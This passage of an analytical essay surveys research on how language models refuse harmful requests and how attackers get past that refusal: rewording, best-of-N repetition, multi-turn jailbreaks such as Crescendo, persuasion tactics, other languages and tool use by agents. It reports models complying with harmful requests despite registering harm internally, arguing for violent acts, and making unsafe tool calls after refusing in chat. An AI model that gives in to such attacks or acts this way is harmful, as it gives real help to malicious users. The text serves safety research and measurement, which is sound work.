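*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later identified several directions that influence refusal independently of one another. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for 11 sets of requests, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything. The researchers concluded that refusal has a shared core and features specific to particular subjects and styles. They studied three models with 7 to 9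 billion parameters and don't assume that larger ones work the same way.

The refusal direction also differs between some languages. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that researchers first demonstrated a single refusal direction in English. Later work found nearly parallel directions in other languages, which suggested that refusal might carry over easily. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found a close match with English only for Belarusian, while the directions for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged substantially. Bashkir did have a refusal signal, but it peaked in later layers than the English one. This looks like an internal sign of mismatched generalisation, although a different internal location doesn't by itself show that a model refuses less often in Bashkir.

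The training method also affects how robust refusal is. Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, doesn't reduce general ability, and responds to small corrections. None of their three methods met all of these goals.

Perhaps the most important revision is that detecting harm is separate from refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Strengthening the refusal signal tended to make a model refuse without changing its internal judgement of whether the request was harmful. A model can therefore register a request as harmful and still comply, as Claude did in some of the dating-app conversations described earlier.

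Safety-trained models can comply with a malicious request even when they internally register it as harmful. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts (31%) produced an internal signal of danger at the model's 20th layer but still led to a harmful answer. This gap between detecting harm and refusing can persist over a whole conversation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that signals of harmfulness remained easier to detect than signals related to refusal, and generally became clearer as an attack went on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that recognition of harm also strengthened as a harmful response grew longer, although the signal was hard to read from the words of the response.

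Researchers can read signals of harmfulness and refusal from a model's activations, but this doesn't prove that the model uses them when it generates a response. Attacks may also weaken both signals, since *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness and refusal directions before the response begins. It also describes a training method that ties the two directions together, which made models safer without reducing their general abilities. This supports the idea that the link between detecting harm and refusing is a weak point.

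### When the model can't know

All of the failures described so far are, at least in principle, failures of training. A different problem arises when a malicious request looks exactly like a legitimate one. Similarly, someone who has finished a detective novel and someone who hasn't may use the same words to ask a bookshop assistant who committed the crime.

Suppose that legitimate and malicious users send identical text, and the model refuses a share r of these requests. It can't treat the two groups differently, so

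residual compliance + over-refusal = (1 − r) + r = 100%

If a model can't distinguish malicious from legitimate users who send the same request, refusing 90% of the time means complying with 10% of the malicious users and turning away 90% of the legitimate ones. More safety training can change the refusal rate, but these two error rates will still add up to 100%. To reduce their total, the model or the system around it needs more information about the user or the purpose of the request.

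Many cybersecurity requests could be either malicious or legitimate. Anthropic, explaining the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, describes hacking tasks that have a high potential for harm but are also everyday work for security professionals. The difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and a model can't verify either from a user's message. Anthropic expects to block these tasks on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to trustworthy users. Defenders regularly use some of the techniques that Anthropic prohibits outright, such as evading security software.

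A model may also comply because it sees only part of a plan. The Iranian spyware developer asked for pieces of web development that looked harmless, so the model would have had little basis for refusing. But in the Mexican breach, Claude's early objections show that it had enough information to be suspicious, so a lack of information doesn't excuse its later compliance.

*SEAM* (2026) tested this distinction with computer-using AI agents, on tasks where they could recognise the harm only by combining facts from different screens. When the researchers showed models the relevant pages and asked for a judgement, those with reasoning switched on recommended stopping in 90–97% of harmful tasks and 9–15% of similar harmless ones. Yet agents often went ahead with the harmful tasks. Asking them to check just before the final step reduced harmful confirmations by only 11.5 percentage points with reasoning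 and 5.3 without it.

At that final check, agents said to stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the crucial fact was on the current screen, but in only 2–14% when it had appeared several screens earlier. So models sometimes appear to lack information that they received but didn't use. Better training could help them use it, but can't reveal a purpose that the user has hidden.

### The boundary around a refusal

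These explanations all suggest that a model may refuse a request but comply with a very similar one. In January 2026, Heverin examined this in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*. He took requests for malicious material that GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o had refused and wrote 25 variations of each. He didn't adapt the variations to the model's answers, and he classified the results by hand.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
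|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 66 | 65 |
| Variations tested | 1,649 | 1,625 |
| Variations refused | 94.72% | 95.63% |
| Original requests with at least one variation not refused | 31.8% | 27.7% |

Both models refused over 94% of the variations, but about three in ten of the original requests had at least one version that got partial or full compliance. The failures were also concentrated. If every variation had had the same independent chance of success, the share of requests with at least one success against GPT-4.1 would have been

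1 − 0.9472²⁵ ≈ 74%

The actual share was less than half that. Most requests failed in every version, and the rest succeeded about four times each.

What Heverin asked for mattered more than how the request was phrased. GPT-4.1 failed to refuse 24.0% of variations asking for ransomware text, such as ransom notes, and 9.3% of those asking for a program that records keystrokes. It refused every variation asking for other malware code. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with lower failure rates. One possible reason is that a ransom note is ordinary prose, like material a security instructor might want, while a request for working malware is harder to mistake for a legitimate one. The study cannot establish whether ambiguity or limited training coverage was responsible.

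This small, exploratory study tested two models that are now well behind the best available, and Heverin doesn't claim that the results apply to others. Some variations asked for a more general description or added safety limits, so a few of the "failures" may have been reasonable answers to milder requests. The study also didn't send each original request to the model 25 times unchanged for comparison. Since identical requests can get different responses, some of the apparent effect of rewording may have been chance.

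## What does an attacker gain by persisting?

Part of the gain comes from repetition, as in Heverin's test with 25 variations of each request. Probability theory shows how much an attacker can gain this way without any skill.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and that attempts don't affect one another. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

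chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Two models can each comply with 1% of malicious attempts on average but have different weaknesses. In one, every request has a 1% chance of getting through, while in the other, a tenth of requests each have a 10% chance and the rest have none.

| Attempts per request | Evenly weak model: requests that succeed at least once | Patchy model: requests that succeed at least once |
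|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0% |

A test that sends each request once can't reliably distinguish a model that complies with every request 1% of the time from one that complies with a tenth of requests 10% of the time and never with the rest. After 100 independent attempts at each request, about 63% of requests have worked at least once on the first model, but only 10% on the second. Predicting how a long attack will end therefore requires knowing how the risk is spread across requests as well as the average rate.

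For a given average success rate per attempt, an attacker gets the most requests answered when all requests are equally likely to succeed. The chance that a request is still unanswered after k attempts, (1 − p)ᵏ, is convex in p, so any variation between requests leaves more of them unanswered. Putting the average rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the share of requests answered, and Heverin's GPT-4.1 results fell well below the limit calculated for them.

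The spread also determines how much a developer gains by cutting an attack short. If account bans hold an attacker to 10 attempts per request instead of 100, success against the evenly weak model drops from 63% to under 10%. Against the patchy model it only drops from 10% to 6.5%, and the developer would do better to find and fix the weak tenth. These success rates are averages across requests, but an individual attacker may care about just one. On the patchy model, that request will either almost certainly work within 100 tries or never work.

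Real attempts aren't fully independent, because attackers learn from refusals and can reuse whatever worked, as the developer who sent Claude more than 12,000 extraction requests did. The formula describes an attacker whose chance of success stays the same on every attempt.

### How success grows with attempts

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues repeatedly sent altered versions of 159 harmful requests to Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. The requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection for such tests. For most of the models, average success followed a power law:

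−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and on whether the attack uses text, images or audio. The left side is zero when every request succeeds, and b determines how quickly an attack approaches that point. Suppose, for illustration, that b = 0.3 and an attacker has reached 50% success. Ten times as many attempts would raise that to about 71%, and ten times as many again to about 84%, so the attacker keeps gaining but needs far more attempts for each further gain.

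In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why the average failure rate across requests falls only as a power law, when the chance of continued failure on any one request should shrink exponentially with repeated attempts, which is much faster. They checked the data request by request and found the expected exponential decline. The average falls slowly because it mixes easy requests with very hard ones. Easy requests succeed early, so after many attempts nearly all the remaining failures are on requests with a tiny chance of success.

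If requests' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1 ÷ (k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every request had a 50% chance instead, the average for one attempt would be the same, but the chance that all 9 attempts fail would be only 0.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b over many attempts if the density of requests with success chance p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches zero. The converse also holds under mild conditions.

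Llama 3 8B was the exception. Its success rate rose faster than any power law. This fits the explanation, because the attack eventually worked on every request within the allowed attempts, so no resistant requests were left to slow the rise in the average.

This makes it hard to forecast a long attack from a short test, because the result depends on requests that almost never work, and a short test measures those worst. A request that fails 100 times out of 100 might be impossible. But a request with a 3% chance per attempt would also fail all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), and it would almost certainly work within a few hundred tries. Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by fitting a curve to the whole spread of success chances, including the share of requests too hard to measure individually. On artificial data with a known answer, this cut the relative error in b to about a tenth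 of the usual method's. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) takes a similar approach, treating each request's success chance as an unknown quantity.

The power law is in dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) presents a five-parameter model, borrowed from physics, in which success does not follow a clean power law, and mentions other work in which growth shifted from a power law to an exponential. Several curves can fit the same few hundred attempts and then diverge, so I wouldn't trust any of them far beyond the number of attempts actually made.

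Some testers measure persistence in hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that every leading system could still be broken, but that the time needed for some models had grown from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Breaking safeguards against biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A 100% success rate does not reflect the forty-fold increase over those six months, which could matter a lot in practice if most attackers give up after an evening.

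### Attacks that run through a conversation

So far each attempt has started afresh, but an attacker can also continue the same conversation.

In an early demonstration, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences built on Llama 3 8B. Their designers had reported that automated single-message attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. Experienced human testers tried to get the defended models to comply with 240 HarmBench requests through an ordinary chat window. Up to three testers attempted each request independently, with 30 minutes each. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer, and then GPT-4o, confirmed it.

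The human testers succeeded on more than 70% of requests. On the three defences where the researchers could also run six automated attacks, the testers beat the combined score of all six by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and about 92% of them used more than one message. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, advised caution in comparing people with automated attacks because the set-ups differed. They left it to future work to limit the same people to a single message, which would isolate the effect of conversation.

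In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) used a model, DeepSeek V3.1, in place of human attackers. It held several conversations about each request in parallel, each with up to five turns, and abandoned those that were going badly. Young tested ten models this way in December 2025, using 100 harmful requests for each.

| Model | Requests that succeeded | Average turns | Queries sent to the model |
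|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.0 | 115 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 1.1 | 306 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 1.6 | 715 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 2.0 | 2,409 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1.6 | 1,269 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 3.6 | 3,318 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 9.8 | 8,038 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 11.4 | 7,974 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 22.7 | 4,260 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 17.2 | 2,804 |

Attackers gained little by persisting against Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3, which usually complied with the opening message, but they gained a lot against the GPT-OSS models, where the attack needed about 80 queries per request. Even so, the whole experiment cost around $2,400 for 839 successes, or less than $3 each.

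These figures have some weak points. DeepSeek V3.1 was attacker, judge and one of the targets. A second judge, Llama Guard 3, gave the same verdict on 78.8% of a sample of 500 conversations. Where the two disagreed, DeepSeek was more often the one that labelled the conversation harmful, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. The average turn counts seem to include failed attacks, because they equal all the stored turns divided by all 100 requests, although Young presents them as turns to a successful jailbreak. Young also calls the tested models "frontier", but they include no GPT-5, Claude or Gemini model.

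### Cisco's tests

Those models do appear in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the networking company Cisco that covers 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and together the models faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt.

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
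|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The Next Web has since linked the highest figure to biological weapons. Its July 2026 article, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, repeated a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons. The headline added that attack success rates "hit 88%". But the 88.30% is the result for one configuration of Grok on a broad mixture of attacks, with topics ranging from murder to branded content, so it isn't a success rate for questions about biological weapons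 and doesn't apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

Cisco has a commercial interest here. In its summary, it concludes that protection has to move outside the model and mentions AI Defense, its product meant to provide that protection. The numbers may still be right, but readers can't easily check them. Conley and Chang took the success labels from an existing dataset without rejudging the responses, and they don't say how much of the labelling was automated. They tested models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add. They also chose prompts partly because those prompts tended to work, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary misuse succeeds.

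An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found a similar range of success rates, from 25.86% for a small Google model to 92.78% for Mistral Large 2, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. These rates were two to ten times those for single prompts.

In both Young's study and Cisco's, switching on a model's reasoning made attacks succeed less often. The success rate fell from 97% to 42% for Kimi K2 and from 88% to 43% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Persistence still helped attackers, but much less. Young notes that some other attacks exploit a model's visible reasoning and succeed more often when it is on, so reasoning isn't a general defense.

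### More conversation or just more tries?

An attacker who sends ten messages has ten chances to succeed, so some of the apparent effect of conversation in these studies could come from repeated attempts rather than from conversation weakening the model's resistance.

Cisco's comparison can't settle this, since its single prompts and its conversations seem to have covered different material. Among single prompts, requests for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice succeeded most often, while the conversations used a separate list of topics. That difference may explain why attacks on all three Amazon models succeeded less often in conversation than with single prompts, by 26 to 35 percentage points, since a longer conversation is unlikely to make a model that much safer.

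Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, varied the number of tries directly. They ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with up to 50 interactions per request and then with at most 10, few retries and no fresh starts. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Attack | Up to 50 interactions | Up to 10 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% |
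| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% |

With fewer interactions, the success rates of three of the five attacks fell by between 20 and 35 percentage points, so the number of tries had accounted for much of their success. Crescendo and Foot-In-The-Door, which both escalate gradually, gained little from the extra interactions. Each attack came with its own judge, and some were lenient. When three judges had to agree and attacks were limited to 10 interactions, none succeeded more than 25.2% of the time on GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues also found that repeating a single strategy eventually worked about as well as using a collection of different ones, which again suggests that the number of tries matters.

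*M2S* (2025) also reports that successful conversations often worked as well or better when condensed into a single message. If so, the content built up over the conversation would have been enough in those cases, without the model's step-by-step agreement.

The most informative experiment so far may be Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They took attacks that had succeeded over two to five turns, deleted the earliest messages, and sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies. They then looked for the shortest remainder that got about as far as the original attack, and divided its length by the original length:

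ratio = messages still needed ÷ messages in the original attack

For two-message attacks, the ratio is 0.5 if the last message alone was enough and 1 if both were needed. It averaged 0.73 for one attack method and 0.68 for another, so the last message alone was enough in 54% and 64% of cases, respectively. For five-message attacks by the first method, the ratio averaged 0.51 over 111 successes.

This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. About half of the conversation was unnecessary once the attacker knew what to send, but five-message attacks still needed two or three messages on average. If the earlier messages had no effect, the final message would always have been enough, and the ratio for these attacks would have been 0.2. The true dependence on history may be a little stronger than the ratio suggests, because the researchers tried several shortened versions and kept the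 shortest that worked. Since replies vary randomly, a short version sometimes works by luck.

Wei, Lee and Erichson also stress that a message can be unnecessary when the conversation is replayed but still have been needed to find the later messages. I think this help in finding later messages is the main advantage an attacker gets from conversation. Attackers can learn from a refusal or a partial answer what the model will and won't do, but someone who resends the same request a hundred times doesn't use that information.

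There is also evidence for a larger effect. In *MultiBreak* (2026), prompts that looked benign individually became effective attacks when combined into a conversation, and success rose even on the kinds of harm where single messages had worked least. However, the comparison counts a six-turn conversation and a single message as one attempt each. In *MUSE* (2026), successful Crescendo attacks first achieved full compliance after an average of 5.8 turns for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 7.0 for the other models tested. These averages don't establish that resistance erodes gradually, because they exclude failed attacks and because an attack designed to begin innocently is unlikely to succeed on its first message.

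A fair comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks would give both the same requests, the same judge and the same number of queries. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came close in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, a Google DeepMind study. They trained models to search for messages that would produce a chosen behaviour, over one turn or several, and counted every query to the target. Whether several turns beat one depended on the task and the model, but searching made a bigger difference than the number of turns. With a few thousand queries, methods that learned from the target's replies succeeded 77% of the time on the jailbreaking task, while fixed conversations from existing tests found few failures or none.

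So extra tries and feedback explain much of what these studies attribute to conversation, and probably most of it for some attacks. The conversation history also seems to contribute, but nobody has produced an estimate of its effect that holds across models.

### Does one answer lead to another?

Attackers who escalate gradually expect that a model which has helped a little will help more. This is plausible because the tendency to continue text consistently, described earlier, could carry over from one reply to the next. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites average success rates of 84 to 94% for attacks that move from innocuous requests to harmful ones. It also cites a finding that placing hundreds of demonstrations in the conversation makes harmful compliance more likely.

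High success rates don't prove that the earlier answers caused the later ones, though. A randomly chosen request has a 1% chance of working on the patchy model, but a request that has already worked once has a 10% chance of working again. The chance is higher because the first success showed that the request was one the model is weak against, not because the first answer changed the model's behavior. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to replace the model's earlier reply with a refusal and keep everything else the same.

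Persuasion studies draw on the psychological finding that people who have agreed to something small tend to agree to something larger. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes research on models from three leading companies by Lennart Meincke and colleagues, including the psychologist Robert Cialdini. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, seven of Cialdini's principles of influence raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3%. Staying consistent with an earlier commitment is only one of the seven, so the overall rise can't be credited to it. The models also complied with more than a third of the requests without persuasion, which suggests that many weren't requests they firmly refused.

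Earlier refusals may instead work against the attacker. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) uses the term "refusal inertia" for a model's tendency to stay consistent and refuse again once it has refused in a conversation. In its experiment, an attacker tried to make a model accept false statements about 50 subjects, starting a new conversation for each of eight attempts. The model accepted a false statement at least once on 96% of the subjects. That fits refusal inertia, since the model never saw its earlier refusals, but the result could also mean that the model was easy to persuade and the attacker had eight chances. The experiment also tested only factual persuasion, and models may respond differently to malicious requests.

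If refusal inertia extends to malicious requests, an attacker who meets a firm refusal does better to start a new conversation than to argue. This pattern would also strengthen the case for safeguards that track refusals across conversations.

A related trick from human psychology is to make a large request, expecting a refusal, and then retreat to a smaller one. People agree to the smaller request more often than when it is made alone. In a language model, inertia would instead make agreement less likely after the first refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tests this because earlier work had not studied it directly.

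### Agents that work over many steps

An agent takes many actions in response to one instruction, so a long interaction doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is pressuring it. The published results suggest this distinction matters.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against an automated attacker that broke an illegal task into stages, posed as a harmless user, and adapted its follow-up requests to what the agent did. Judge models tracked which stages were complete. On scenarios from AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents, the agents completed substantially more of the illegal work than they did when given a single prompt. The attacker also outperformed multi-turn attacks designed for chatbots and adapted to agents.

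Long interactions look less dangerous without an adaptive attacker. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often eight models refused AgentHarm tasks in a single exchange and over a longer run with working tools. The rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, with four models refusing more in the longer runs and four refusing less. The tests were built separately, so the researchers treat the comparison as indicative only.

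The longer runs counted as refusals if they *ended* in a refusal, which can hide harmful steps the agent took earlier. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that agents sometimes refuse at once and sometimes only after several steps. It suggests that the early steps often look harmless, so an agent will run a search for a harmful purpose and then decline the harmful action itself. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a collection of more than 2,500 agent runs averaging 14.7 turns, therefore judges whether an agent was right to continue or refuse as the user's intentions and permissions changed. A chatbot that refuses late usually still withholds the answer, but an agent that copies a confidential database and then refuses to send it anywhere leaves a copy behind.

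## Does refusal carry over from one kind of request to another?

Safety training covers only a sample of harmful requests, so developers rely on generalisation. A model that has learned to refuse some harmful requests should also refuse others that would do the same harm but differ in subject, wording, language or task. For example, a bookshop assistant that has learned not to name the murderer in one novel should also refuse to name the murderer in other novels or to email a customer the last chapter.

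The cleanest test takes requests that a model refuses, changes one feature of each while keeping the harm the same, and counts how many now get through:

failure to carry over = refused requests that succeed in the changed form ÷ all refused requests

A few refused requests would succeed by chance even if they were resubmitted unchanged. Many studies compare average success rates, which doesn't show whether the requests that succeeded were ones the model had refused before.

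### Persuading someone else to do it

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, used their Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) to test whether models would try to talk people into harmful acts. The researchers were from FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and several universities.

The model under test is told to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disagreeing (a belief of at most 20 on a scale from 0 to 100). A separate model judges whether each message attempts persuasion, and another identifies outright refusals. Conversations last three rounds, but the main results come from the first reply.

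APE has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers harmful. The last category covers physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, torture and the sexual assault of minors.

The test counts how often a model tries to persuade someone and doesn't measure whether it succeeds. Researchers can't ethically test whether a model could recruit real people for terrorism, and a simulated user's reaction is a poor guide to a real person's. An argument that fails with one person may also work on another.

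Every model argued for the harmless statements. On the harmful acts, GPT-4o tried to persuade in most cases, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in around 30%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and the small Llama 3.1 8B refused almost all of the harmful requests.

Kowal and colleagues then turned the 100 harmful statements into direct requests for help. GPT-4o refused all 100, but its refusal didn't fully carry over to persuasion, which it had attempted on 59 of the same topics. The harm differs slightly between the two versions, because someone who asks for help planning a murder wants usable instructions, while an argument in favour of murder contains none, and a model may treat it as a debating exercise. But an argument aimed at a particular person who has just objected is hard to dismiss as an exercise.

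The result doesn't depend much on the choice of evaluator. GPT-4o's rate on the harmful acts ranged from 56% to 74% across five evaluator models, and three human labellers agreed with the original evaluator on 84% of a mixed sample of messages. Fine-tuning GPT-4o to remove its safeguards reduced refusals from between 9% and 39%, depending on the type of harm, to 2% or less.

FAR.AI told the developers what it had found. By August 2025, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less likely to argue for extreme acts than earlier versions, according to *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* also describes large reductions for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

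The improvement at Google didn't last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the harmful acts, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90% of requests with reasoning set low and about 25% with reasoning set high. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 35%. A plainer prompt still produced attempts to persuade on 75% of the harmful topics. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro, and compliance had risen and fallen across successive Gemini Pro releases with no overall trend.

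The GPT and Claude results show that developers can almost eliminate this kind of compliance, but they may not mean that refusal now generalises better. Both companies knew about the test by then, and may simply have added harmful persuasion to the requests their models learn to refuse. A better test of generalisation would use another indirect task that nobody had yet reported to the companies.

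### The same request in another language

Begmuratov reran part of APE on four open-weight models in early 2026, using 100 conspiracy theories. The models attempted persuasion on 85–100% of the theories, and the small models' safety training seemed weaker in Uzbek.

Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *IndicSafeEval*, ran a much larger test of languages. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite 300 harmful questions using each of six persuasion strategies, such as appeals to authority, then machine-translated the rewritten questions into Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Punjabi. They tested five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters on the resulting 7,200 prompts. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, where 1 meant refusal, 2 a hint, 3 partial compliance, and 4 or 5 a successful attack.

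| Model (average of four languages) | Refusal | Hint | Partial compliance | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 18.9% | 6.1% | 4.7% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.3% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 5.5% | 15.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3 Nanda 10B | 38.9% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 38.9% |

The separate rates matter because a lower success rate doesn't always mean more refusals. Attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded less often in Punjabi (65.1%) than in Hindi (71.6%), but Llama also refused fewer of the Punjabi prompts (3.4%, compared with 15.3%). The difference came from partial compliance, which was 24.6% in Punjabi and 8.2% in Hindi. Llama seems to have been just as likely to attempt an answer in Punjabi, but less able to give a useful one.

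Mondal and colleagues suspect that weak fluency explains other low rates too. On one set of Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, success rose from 68.9% to 82.2% when the model answered in English. Fluency explains Nanda's results less well, because a model that struggled with a language should give more muddled answers, not more explicit refusals. Nanda's developers trained it mainly on Hindi and English, and it refused 15% of prompts in Hindi, 55% in Punjabi and 60% in Bengali.

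Attacks in English succeeded 66.2% of the time, about as often as in Marathi and Bengali, less often than in Hindi (72.3%) and more often than in Punjabi (58.6%). If the only problem were that refusal failed to carry over from English, attacks in English should have succeeded least often. However, this comparison is a weak test, because the persuasive wording had already overcome most refusals in English, leaving few that could fail to carry over to another language.

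Wording had a clearer effect than language. Compared with the plain questions, persuasive versions in the Indian languages raised the attack success rate by 39.1 percentage points for Qwen3, 31.6 for Gemma and 11.0 for Llama. Llama had less room to get worse because its rate for plain questions was already about 58% (calculated by subtracting the increase).

Attack success also varied by subject, averaging 46% across the four languages for prompts about hate speech and 72% for prompts about illegal activity. Hate speech may be easier to recognise from its vocabulary.

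The absolute rates are probably a little high, because the judge model classified 73% of a sample of 400 responses as successful attacks, while human reviewers classified 67% that way. The main experiment leaves out the strongest commercial models. In a smaller test on prompts about physical harm, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 34.8% of the time in Hindi and 52.7% in Bengali, so the gap between languages isn't limited to open models.

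### From describing an act to performing it

An agent can do harm by calling a tool, which means sending a structured command to other software, for example to transfer money or open a patient's file. Nearly all the refusals that models learn from are text, so a model that won't describe a harmful act might still carry it out.

Evidence from 2025 suggested that refusal in chat may not carry over to tool use. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the same model refused in chat. However, people had reworded the tasks for the agent, so the tools weren't the only difference.

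*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* separates the possible causes by changing the set-up one step at a time. It gave eight open models the same harmful tasks from AgentHarm, first in ordinary chat, then with the relevant tools visible but instructions to reply in words, and finally with instructions to use the tools.

| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible | Refused when told to use tools |
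|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |

Seven of the eight models refused about 90% or more of requests in chat, but their refusal rates ranged from 10% to 79% when they had to act. Telling a model that it was an agent without showing it any tools made little difference. Showing the tools reduced refusals in every model. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because a judge model assessed the chat replies, while the researchers checked for actual tool calls in the two conditions with tools. But refusals fell further in all eight models between those two conditions, which used the same scoring.

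In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often a model that refuses a request in chat makes an unsafe tool call for the same request. They wrote 2,304 harmful and harmless prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matching versions with and without tools. They used fixed rules to flag unsafe calls, such as one that skipped a required approval. Of the harmful requests that each model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3 14B) led to an unsafe call when tools were available.

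Both models had refused most harmful requests in chat (67% for Command R and 75% for Qwen3), so the chat results gave little warning of the difference. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. It was also reluctant to use tools for harmless requests.

Adding a safety reminder to the models' instructions reduced the failures in all five, from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts mentioned tools whenever tools were available, so they can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording.

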